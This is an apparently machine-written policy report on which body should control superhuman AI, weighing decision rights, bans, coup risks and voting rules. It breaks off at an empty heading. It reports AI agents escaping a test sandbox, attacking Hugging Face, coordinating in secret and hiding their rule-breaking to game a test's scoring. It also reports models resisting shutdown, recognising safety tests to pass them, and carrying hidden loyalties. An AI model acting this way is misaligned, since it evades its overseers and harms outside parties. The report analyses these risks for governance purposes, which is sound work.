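# Who Should Control Superhuman AI: A National Government, a Multinational Agency or a Public-Interest Trust

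## What it means to control a superhuman AI, and who does so now

A superhuman AI is an AI system that outperforms the best humans at most intellectual work, including designing better AI. Frontier developers, the organisations that train the most capable AI models of their time, are trying to build one. In the United States, the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Training produces model weights, a very long list of numbers that determines how the model responds to input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A developer can therefore withdraw a model at any time until it publishes the weights.

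Many people call such a system a "superintelligence", but that word is now ambiguous in American usage. In September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the official term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In a federal document the phrase may now refer to any AI, including systems that nobody thinks are superhuman.

People in the industry treat superhuman AI as near. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, nearly twelve years of revenue at the company's third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion. He interprets its core business plan as building AI that improves AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote "Superintelligence is arriving" in a post quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*,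 and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has said Congress has "maybe a year" to act.

Apart from Hinton, the people making these forecasts are interested parties, and large bets can be wrong. O'Sullivan (2025) argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that the forecasts are themselves a bid for power, because builders who warn of catastrophe cast themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians and win the authority to decide, while present harms such as the surveillance of warehouse workers are overlooked. A self-interested forecast can still come true, but this argument about motives does count against letting the forecasters settle who decides. That question can be addressed before we know whether the forecasts are right, since the disputes of 2026 over who may train, use and switch off AI models all concern systems that already exist.

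### Six decision rights

A company may choose what an AI model is for, while a government chooses who may use it and a supplier chooses whether it has any computers to run on. "Control" is too coarse a word to describe this arrangement, so it is easier to split control into six decision rights and ask who holds each.

The right to build covers decisions to start, continue or pause a training run. In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the company made this decision itself and that the pause weakened its competitive position.

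The right to set aims covers what the developer trains a model to pursue and what it trains or equips the model to refuse. Anthropic exercised this right when it chose different safeguards for its two releases of June 2026, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has safeguards against certain cybersecurity tasks and Mythos 5 has some of them lifted.

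Control also includes the right to decide who may use the model, when, and on what terms. In April 2026, Anthropic gave an earlier Mythos model to selected partners before anyone else so that they could strengthen their defences against cyberattack, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

The right to inspect covers who may examine a model, how closely and for how long. An executive order of June 2026 set up a process that lets federal officials spend up to a month before release vetting the most advanced models for national security risks. Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026) prints the order's text.

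The right to stop covers switching off a model that people are already using. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer after a US government directive barred foreign nationals from both (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

The last part of control is the right to allocate the gains from AI. Today, whoever holds this right decides whether a developer's next billion dollars goes to shareholders, lower prices or another data centre. If AI came to do most paid work, they would decide what income everyone else had to live on.

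These rights depend on one another. An inspector who finds a dangerous model but cannot stop its release can only report the danger. The right to stop a model is useless once its weights are on a thousand private machines.

### Residual control

No list of rights covers every case. Suppose a developer and a government agree that a model must not help anyone design weapons, and the model then turns out to have a dangerous ability that neither side had imagined. The contract doesn't cover that ability, so someone has to decide what to do about it.

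The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart observed in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) that contracts are incomplete, because the parties cannot foresee every contingency or cannot describe it in terms a court could check. They separated the specific rights that a contract spells out from the residual rights that cover everything else, and defined the owner of an asset as the person who holds the residual rights.

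An invented example shows why it matters who owns an asset. Suppose a developer could spend 6 adapting its software to a particular data centre, which would create 10 of value, a net gain of 4. The parties cannot specify the work in a contract in advance, so they bargain afterwards and split evenly whatever they gain by agreeing. If a cloud company owns the data centre, the developer gets nothing without an agreement. It therefore receives 5, less than the 6 it spent, and would have done better not to start. If the developer owns the data centre, it could realise, say, 8 of the 10 alone. It keeps those 8 and gets half of the remaining 2, so it receives 9 after spending 6. The developer therefore has reason to do the work only if it owns the data centre, even though the contracts are the same in both cases. But the cloud company then receives only 1, so it has less reason to make investments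 of its own.

Hart and John Moore extended the argument to whole groups of people in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990). Someone who can shut workers out of an asset they need has power over those workers, though nobody owns them. AI researchers who need a large computing cluster but don't own one are in much the same position as those workers.

Contracts and laws cover most of what happens with a mature technology, so few cases are left to residual control, the right to decide what they don't settle. But a system that outperforms the best humans will do things that no drafter anticipated, so the unsettled cases may be most of what matters. This report therefore uses "controller" to mean a body that holds both residual control and most of the six decision rights.

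Grossman and Hart asked which allocation of ownership leads the bargaining parties to invest efficiently. That standard does not carry over to superhuman AI, because most of the people the AI would affect have no contract with its developer and no part in the bargaining. An arrangement that suits the parties perfectly could be a disaster for everyone else.

### Ownership, regulation and obedience

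Grossman and Hart defined ownership as residual control. In ordinary speech, though, an owner is someone with a claim on the profits, and such an owner could hold a large share of the value of a superhuman AI yet have no real say in whether the company builds it. The clearest example is in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October to sell shares to the public. A single special share, held by a company that the seven co-founders formed, carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no economic rights. Buyers of the ordinary shares get the economic stake, but all of them together have only 49.9% of those votes, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* points out. The founders profit from Anthropic through ordinary shares that they also hold. A trust with no financial interest elects most of the board. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class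 share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that only one of the five classes of common stock is for sale and likens the scheme to older ones in technology and newspapers.

Regulation also differs from control in that a regulator limits what somebody else may decide. Some members of Congress want certain AI companies to preserve a "kill switch", according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Such a law would require a switch to exist, but the company would still decide when to use it. The permanent ban proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders goes much further, since it would leave nobody in the country with the right to build. Licensing falls between the two, because a regulator that approves or refuses each project holds part of the right to build. The difference between regulation and control is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on who makes the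 particular decision.

People most often confuse institutional control with technical control, because lawyers and engineers use the same word for them. Institutional control is about who has the authority to decide, and technical control is about whether the system does what those people intend. Researchers use "alignment" for the part of the technical problem that involves giving the system the right goals.

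A developer can have full authority over an AI system and still fail to control it. OpenAI had authority over its own agents (AI systems that act on a computer without step-by-step instructions), yet it confirmed that they had accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission in the middle of the year (Görgen, 2026, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*). Anthropic reportedly acknowledges in its IPO filing that some models have shown "self-preserving" behaviour to avoid shutdown (International Business Times, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*). If a superhuman model behaved that way, an order from the board to stop it might not work.

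A system in the wrong hands, by contrast, is more dangerous if it is perfectly obedient. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, contends that a world whose armies and police all depend on AI would be extremely precarious even without misalignment, particularly if AI research sped up sharply and one company drew ahead of the rest.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates the two dangers separately for several futures. It grades how likely people are to lose control of AI and how likely the world is to lock in something harmful, such as a permanent authoritarian regime. Private development under light government oversight is rated high for loss of control and medium for bad lock-in, while an American national project is rated high for both. On this view, moving control from companies to a government leaves the danger of losing control of AI about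 the same and increases the danger from powerful people. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and they come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours an eventual global halt.

OpenAI doubts that the two kinds of control stay separate for the most capable systems. It argues that even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. This is plausible, because officials who cannot follow the reasoning behind a system's recommendations will end up approving all of them, and their authority will become a formality. The company therefore proposes limits on how far AI may exceed people, with thresholds based partly on perplexity (a score for how well a model predicts text). The first threshold would require that people can still monitor the model. OpenAI says how far AI should go is a question "that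 society must answer", but it does not name the body that would answer on society's behalf.

### Seven tests for a controller

The main candidates to control a superhuman AI are a national government, an agency created by several states, a trust bound to act for the public, and voters themselves. All of them would inherit the technical problem of controlling it, but they differ in how they fare on seven tests.

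A controller is legitimate if the people it decides for accept its right to decide, or ought to accept it. What people accept can differ from what they ought to accept, since they sometimes support a usurper or resent a fair court. Polls are evidence only of what they accept. In a September 2026 AP-NORC survey that WPXI cites, 64% of Americans thought AI had been developing too fast, which suggests that few of them are content with how developers use the right to build. The result does not show whom they would prefer to have control.

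A controller can be legitimate without being accountable. A president in a final term, for example, was elected but will not face another election. A controller is accountable only if it must explain its decisions to someone who can punish or remove it. According to Görgen, the voluntary accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026 meets neither condition, because no public authority receives the audits or can penalise anyone.

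Competence is the ability to understand what one is deciding about. It requires skilled staff, access to the models and a way to test the developer's claims, and it becomes harder to achieve as the models improve. Developers cannot take their own competence for granted either. Bilge (2026), writing for the campaign group ControlAI in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether its models had crossed a dangerous threshold.

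Speed is the ability to decide before events make the decision pointless. It conflicts with accountability, because giving reasons and holding hearings takes time. The June directive on Fable 5 arrived three days after the model's launch, which is very fast for a government, and according to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Legislatures, by contrast, debate in public and may not finish until the models they are debating are obsolete.

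A controller is captured when a faction, a company, a state or its own leaders divert it from its purpose. Every regulator faces some risk of capture, but the controller of a superhuman AI would face far more because control of the AI is worth so much more. The danger from the controller's own leaders deserves as much attention as the familiar danger from lobbyists.

Gains are shared fairly if the people who bear the risks and lose work also receive the benefits. Whether they do depends heavily on who is counted. A government might share generously with its citizens and give nothing to people in other countries, who will also live with the system's consequences.

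The seventh test is reversibility, or whether people can take the power back from a controller that has turned out badly. Anthropic's charter gives a small example. According to International Business Times, if the company that holds the founders' special share has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share lapses without compensation. This does provide a way to take the power back, but only when founders leave, however badly they might govern while they stay. Reversibility probably deserves extra weight, since a mistake on any of the other six tests is much less serious if someone can correct it.

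### Who holds the rights in the United States

In late 2026 the boards and executives of a handful of companies hold most of the six rights. Congress never voted to give them this authority. They have it because whoever has the weights and the machines decides any question that no law or contract settles. The June order on pre-release vetting does not change this, because participation is voluntary and section 3(c), which Mondaq's *Trump’s New AI Frontier* quotes, rules out reading the section as authority for a mandatory licence.

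"Boards and executives" is a simplification. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the founders, with the employees' support, can overrule the trust that elects most of the directors. Outside investors have few votes but other means of influence. According to Financial Express' *Why did US restrict Claude Fable?*, Amazon, a major investor, was reportedly among those who warned officials about Fable 5 before the government acted.

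Cloud and chip suppliers formally hold none of the rights, but they own what every developer needs, which gives them the kind of leverage that Hart and Moore described. The strength of that leverage depends on the contracts and on whether a developer can switch to a rival supplier.

The state has no general say over what companies build or what aims they give their models, but it has strong powers to restrict access to those models. The directive of June 2026 was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review. Officials relied on rules written long before such models existed, an example of a struggle over residual control.

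In *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, Rhodes (2026) complains that the companies say only government can slow them down, while the government says the market will set the pace. But both hold rights they could use. The table lists who holds which rights over models whose weights the developer keeps private.

| Decision right | Company boards and executives | Investors | Cloud and chip suppliers | The state |
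|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Start and pause training runs | Provide or withhold money; outside investors have few votes at Anthropic | Can refuse or ration computing power, within their contracts | Requires no federal licence |
| Set aims | Choose training goals and safeguards | No direct say | No direct say | No general power; can prosecute criminal use |
| Grant access | Choose customers, terms and release dates | No direct say | Choose which models to offer on their own platforms | Can bar foreign nationals through export controls |
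| Inspect | Run their own tests and pick outside testers | See what the company discloses | See little beyond the use of their own machines | Can vet a model for up to 30 days before release, if the developer agrees |
| Stop | Can switch off any model they host | Can sell their shares, but cannot order a shutdown | Can cut off computing power, within their contracts | Has forced a withdrawal through export controls; "kill switch" laws remain proposals |
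| Allocate gains | Set prices and decide what to reinvest | Share in the company's value | Earn revenue from computing contracts | Taxes profits and incomes |

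## What changes when AI exceeds human ability

Every entry in that table depends on the assumption that whoever holds a right can use it. For example, a board must be able to switch off a model it wants to stop, and an official must be able to learn something true by inspecting one. Three arguments challenge this assumption for superhuman AI. Some people conclude that no institution could control such a system, so nobody should build one. Others worry that the people in charge of it would no longer need soldiers and officials to carry out their orders. The third argument is that it is difficult to supervise something that understands more than its supervisor does. A reader can accept any one of these arguments and reject the other two.

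### The case for prohibition

The argument for a ban runs roughly as follows:

1. A system far more capable than people could evade their oversight and resist a shutdown.
2. Nobody knows how to build such a system so that it reliably would not.
3. If people lost control of one, they might never regain it, and the result could be human extinction.
4. No government would gain from owning one, because the government could not make it obey.

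Therefore no company, government or agency should build one.

The campaign group ControlAI has done most to turn this into legislation. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, its founder, Andrea Miotti, calls for a worldwide ban and argues that merely slowing down would do nothing about the danger. But he defines superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity "and which no human can control", so his premise that it is an extinction risk is true by definition. His definition leaves open whether an AI that outperforms people at intellectual work would have to fit that description.

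The fourth premise separates this case from the case against nuclear weapons. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, points out in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that a nuclear weapon is an instrument and cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist a shutdown. The Labour MP Alex Sobel, in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, calls a superintelligent system "a threat actor in its own right", as dangerous to the country that built it as to any other. If they are right, the winner of a race to build such a system gets nothing it can use. But a government that trusts its own engineers to keep control will expect to gain enormously from winning. Much therefore depends on whether governments believe the second premise.

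Browne was one of more than 800 prominent figures who signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public widely consents. Miotti lists Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, among the other signatories. Someone would eventually have to decide whether both conditions had been met, and the statement does not name anyone to do so.

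The two bills of September 2026 have no such exit. Sobel introduced the British one, which ControlAI had drafted, on 8 September. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* forbids systems that could seriously damage national security because they can neutralise, circumvent or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A developer might discover too late that it had built such a system, so the draft also covers what it calls precursors. Suppliers of computing power would keep registers of their customers. Developers would have to take precautions against material improvements in AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people, acquire money and develop dangerous technology. Work aimed at letting AI do AI research largely by itself would be a crime. Offenders could face life in prison, and companies could be fined £18 million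 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar changed which AI systems their bill would ban between announcing it on 3 September and introducing it three weeks later. As announced, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would have outlawed AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which some products already on sale arguably do. The version introduced covers AI that surpasses people across most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). It would also halt the training and modification of any system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place.

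Neither bill looks likely to become law soon. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support Sobel's, but the government called it the wrong approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). Ministers are considering narrower measures on national security risks instead, according to Figueiredo (*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gave the American bill "long odds" in a Republican Congress. That was before the November elections, in which Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But the president can veto any bill, and an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate (Rob Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves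 us from AI disaster*). Even if every Democrat voted to override a veto of the ban, about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join them.

### Whether the argument misdescribes the technology

A software veteran replying to Miotti in Persuasion rejects this whole account. The veteran argues that intelligence is a loose judgement like beauty, so it makes little sense to speak of machines overtaking people on a single scale. Programs have written other programs since Fortran, the veteran adds, and virtually every process of improvement eventually levels off. The veteran also attributes the idea that machines will develop their own goals to science fiction, and considers AI easier to understand than older software because anyone can click on a chatbot's "thinking" display and read how it interprets an instruction.

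The point about intelligence weakens the American definition, which compares AI with human cognitive performance. It hardly affects the British one, because a court could decide whether a system can defeat the police without deciding how intelligent it is. Improvement probably will level off, but the reply doesn't show that it will do so near the human level. The claim about transparency conflicts with OpenAI's statement that its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

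The essay's better objection is that a ban could block useful work. An AI that could help design a deadly virus might also help design a vaccine against it, or even a universal one. Miotti answers that a ban would not affect AI for science and defence. That is hard to accept in full, because his group's own draft extends its precautions to any capability likely to carry over into the four listed skills. Under the draft, a developer charged with intentional development could not argue in defence that the work was meant to produce benefits. The Home Secretary would have to keep the burden in proportion to the risk, but the rules would surely still restrict some useful biology.

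Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states should act on the risk of extinction from AI despite uncertainty about how likely it is. They acknowledge that scientists have no agreed probability for extinction, and that most experts who warn of it don't claim a high one. Their case rests on the precautionary principle, which holds that states should not wait for full certainty when delay could do irreversible harm. This is a good reason to regulate AI. It is less clearly a reason to ban it, because a ban could also do irreversible harm if people die for lack of a vaccine that AI might have helped develop.

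### What the Hugging Face incident shows

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that the agents escaped their isolated environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions, and they tried to hide it, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

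METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, although press accounts said they were stealing the answers to their assignment.

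OpenAI's delay in identifying the attackers is at least as troubling as the escape. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, but OpenAI did not discover until the 20th that its own agents were the likely attackers, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). For a week, a leading developer did not know what hundreds of its agents had done. Anthropic also discovered that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, and Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

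This is strong evidence that developers contain their current agents badly, but weaker evidence for the second premise of the case for prohibition. Some of the failures came from ordinary mistakes that engineers know how to fix. Anthropic and a contractor misunderstood each other about whether the test environment was connected to the internet, and Meta misconfigured a test. The OpenAI agents were pursuing a good result on a task people had set them, which is quite different from pursuing power or survival. OpenAI regained control, so the incident does not show whether a loss of control would be permanent. It also gives no reason to think that a ministry or an international agency would have built a better sandbox.

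An AI can do damage by pursuing an assigned goal through forbidden means, which undercuts the *Persuasion* reply's suggestion that an AI must develop its own goals to become dangerous.

### OpenAI's alternative to a ban

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a position between prohibition and business as usual. They said OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. The limits they propose could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman called this a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces.

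One of those details is the metric, perplexity. If a model assigned probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the words that actually came next in a text, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/4 scores 4, one that always gives it 1/2 scores 2, and a perfect predictor scores 1.

Perplexity is a sensible way to compare models with one another, provided that everyone uses the same text, but an odd way to compare them with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even quite small models of the time beat people at this task, years before AI was widely considered superhuman. Perplexity also doesn't account for how many agents are working together. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would score no better together than one of them would alone. OpenAI would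 therefore have to rely mainly on the "other evaluations" it would use alongside perplexity, and it has not said what they are.

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning and technology, seems too harsh when he dismisses OpenAI's principles as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. A rule that stopped training until people could monitor the model again would be a real limit, even if it later moved. But Downes has a point if the developer decides when confidence has grown enough to move the limit. OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. A moving limit would therefore need much the same oversight as a ban, with someone to measure the models, check the results and stop anyone who exceeds it.

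### Rule without people who can refuse

If engineers solve the technical problem, the danger that remains is an obedient AI in the wrong hands.

A ruler needs thousands of people to arrest opponents, collect taxes and keep the power stations running, and those people can refuse. In August 1991 Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check, even in established democracies. Their argument depends on three premises: rulers need the cooperation of many people, AI could do those people's work, and the AI would obey orders that some of those people would have refused.

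"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three routes to a coup. A head of government or military commander could replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to that person. The leaders of an AI project could build secret loyalties into their systems, so that military robots pass every security test and later turn on the government that bought them. Since AI increasingly helps to build AI, a model with a hidden loyalty might also pass it on to its successors. Finally, a few insiders could keep for themselves an AI that is superhuman at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design, and use it to gather power until they can stage a coup. Openly replacing staff is mostly a danger from governments and secret loyalty mostly from developers, while insiders in either could hoard access.

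The first route doesn't require superhuman AI. A system as good as an ordinary clerk can replace the clerk, although replacing soldiers also takes robots. This danger could therefore arrive earlier than the one that worries ControlAI.

Replacing an army with AI would take time, which would give courts, legislators and voters a chance to notice. But each replacement may look like a reasonable saving, particularly if a rival state is doing the same, and a secret loyalty would be designed to escape notice. Human refusal was never very reliable, however, and many soldiers have obeyed murderous orders. An AI that refuses every unlawful order might protect a constitution better than frightened conscripts do.

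Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar base their proposals on the same hope. They want developers to write and enforce rules against this kind of misuse and to audit their models for secret loyalties. They also want several independent bodies to have access to the most capable systems, so that no small group has them to itself. They say governments should adopt principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, to prevent one person from rewriting the rules against coups in all of an army's AI systems.

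Supporters of prohibition fear an AI that disobeys, but protection against coups requires one that sometimes does. Both aims can be met if the AI may decline an order but never resists a shutdown. However, a would-be dictator could then shut down every system that declined and replace it with one that obeyed, so the power to shut down AI needs its own check. *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down models it considers too dangerous. That power would be very useful against runaway agents, but a president attempting a coup could also use it against any AI that was helping the coup's opponents.

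### An overseer who understands less than the system

Even a well-meaning controller has to understand the system it controls. People can check work they could have done themselves, but when the system does work they couldn't do, they have to rely on information from the system or the company that made it. Either may be mistaken or have reason to mislead them.

A safety test can lose its value if dangerous models can tell when they are being tested and behave like safe ones. As an invented example, suppose 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and an inspector's test flags nine of them, along with nine of the 90 safe models. Of the 82 models that pass, one is dangerous, or about 1.2%. Now suppose the dangerous models recognize the test and behave exactly like safe ones. The test flags one of them and passes nine. Of the 90 models that pass, nine are dangerous, or 10%, the same share as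 before testing. The inspector would see similar pass rates in the two cases, 82% and 90%.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has studied what it calls cheating, where a model goes outside its task or breaks the rules it was given. According to Mondaq, the institute's research suggests that cheating could become harder to detect and more damaging as models improve. The institute is also in a weak position to look for cheating because companies let it test their models only voluntarily, as Browne notes. Wiblin suspects that the Chinese government may, through theft, have more extensive access to American frontier models than the US government does.

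Societies do, however, routinely supervise experts. Ministers oversee bridge building without knowing how to design a bridge, and most bridges stay up. Checking a mathematical proof is usually easier than finding it, and an overseer could also use one AI to check another. These methods work well when mistakes show up soon, when people survive them, and when the experts are independent of one another. The results of a superhuman AI's advice may take decades to appear. Overseers also cannot safely assume that AIs are independent, because 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. A model from a different developer would probably be a better checker than a second copy of the same model.

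ControlAI's draft describes a testing method that any overseer could use. Inspectors could test a system without the developer watching or keeping a record of how the test worked. This would make it much harder for a company to train its models to pass, but it wouldn't help against a system that could recognise a test by itself.

### A ban also needs an enforcer

Even a ban on superhuman AI would leave the question of who should be in control, because somebody would have to enforce it. Under the British draft, the Home Secretary could send in inspectors, suspend work on reasonable suspicion, and issue emergency directions for up to six months at a time, even to a developer that had broken no rule. To renew a direction, the minister would have to give Parliament a statement of reasons. Of the six decision rights, the minister would hold the rights to inspect and to stop, along with a veto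 over what anyone builds. The minister could also propose new forbidden skills and research goals, which is a good deal of residual control, although Parliament would have to approve each addition. A member of the government would therefore be enforcing the ban, although it would bind the government as well.

The Home Secretary's powers would largely stop at the UK border. The draft covers activities that take place in substantial part in the United Kingdom, including those directed from abroad, so a laboratory working entirely in California could ignore it. The draft therefore obliges the minister to seek a treaty (treaty inspection is covered under multinational agencies). Miotti prefers a coalition of strong countries to a global regulator. Its members would ban superintelligence at home and use deterrence and their control over the chip supply to stop anyone else from building it. In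 practice, the coalition would decide for every country outside it whether superintelligence could be built there.

An enforcer would face the other two problems as well. It would have to recognise a forbidden system before it was finished, with no more insight than other overseers have. Sanders and Casar want their new agency to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it finds, so its officials would have access to an extremely valuable system until it was destroyed. A ban does lower the stakes in one respect, because an enforcer that follows the rules never controls a superhuman AI of its own.

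The technical premises of the case for prohibition apply to every candidate, because being elected or having a charter doesn't give a controller the means to control a superhuman AI. Until somebody shows how to do it, any acceptable controller must be able to refuse to build one and willing to accept the consequences of refusing. The coup argument also implies that nobody should be able to command the AI without the agreement of people who can say no. Whoever decides will also need sources of information that neither the developer nor the AI controls.

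## One controller or several

Proposals for controlling superhuman AI divide sharply over whether there should be one controller or several. If nobody should command such an AI without the agreement of people who can refuse, those people could be colleagues on one board or competitors with AI systems of their own. With a single controller, a faction or the controller's own leader has only one institution to capture. Several controllers are harder to capture all at once, but they may race one another and skimp on safety, and the most careless may do something the others cannot undo.

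### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use the case to illustrate that when any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone, it will happen more often than it should, even if all of them mean well.

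Each person estimates the value of the step with some error. If the step is harmful, most of them will probably see that, but the most optimistic person in effect decides for everybody, because a single overestimate is enough for the step to happen.

In the paper's model, the step has a true value V, which is negative if the step is harmful. Nobody is selfish or biased towards action, but each person's estimate is V plus a random error. F is the cumulative distribution of those errors. The chance that one person wrongly thinks a harmful step worthwhile is p = 1 − F(−V), and the chance that at least one of N people does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1, then p is about 16%. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about 50% with four people and 58% with five.

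Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, explains that the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else at the auction thought the item was worth less. Sensible bidders therefore bid below their own estimates. By the same logic, a developer that thinks it should publish a powerful model ought to ask why nobody else has published one. Under one set of assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two people should act only if they estimate the value of acting at above 0.54, and each of four only if they estimate it at above 1. Few people could do this calculation in practice, so a more realistic remedy is a majority vote, which replaces the most optimistic judgement with the middle one.

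But if only those able to take the step may vote, the vote excludes anyone who thought the step unwise and never acquired the means to take it. A vote among frontier developers would have this defect, because people who think nobody should build superhuman AI don't usually start companies to build it.

The main objection to deferring to the group comes from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that a rule of deferring to the group might not have made history go better, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its case on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that other pressures to conform may have held back too many initiatives in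 the past. One could add that no disaster so far has been bad enough to end human history. In any case, a rule that requires several people to agree before anyone publishes model weights can still leave every employee free to blow the whistle.

### Five holders or five votes

Suppose, using invented numbers, that five organisations each hold a dangerous model, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly releasing its weights, which nobody could then recall. If their errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful release is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With one holder it is 5%. If five people with the same independent 5% chance of error hold the model jointly, and three must agree to a release, the chance is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵, or about 0.12%. Compared with a single holder, five equally fallible decision-makers make a wrongful release nearly five times as likely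 if each can act alone, but about forty times less likely if three must agree.

Sharing control can keep a group from acting when it needs to. Suppose a model already in use has to be shut down, and each of five members independently backs the shutdown with a probability of 0.9. If the decision must be unanimous, the shutdown goes ahead only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If three votes are enough, it goes ahead 99% of the time. If five rivals each run a copy of the model instead, the chance of ending the danger is again 59%, because it continues until all of them stop.

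| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Chance of a wrongful release | Chance that a needed shutdown succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 90% |
| Five rivals, each with a copy | 23% | 59% |
| Five members, unanimity | Below 0.0001% | 59% |
| Five members, three votes | 0.12% | 99% |

Bostrom and colleagues treat a veto as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic member decides. Their main example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. If any single member could order a shutdown, a needed shutdown would almost always happen. But if each of five members independently had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the group would shut the system down needlessly about 23% of the time. That may be acceptable for a research model that engineers can restart the next morning, but much less so for one that runs hospitals.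 The controllers need not use the same voting rule for every type of decision.

### Correlated errors

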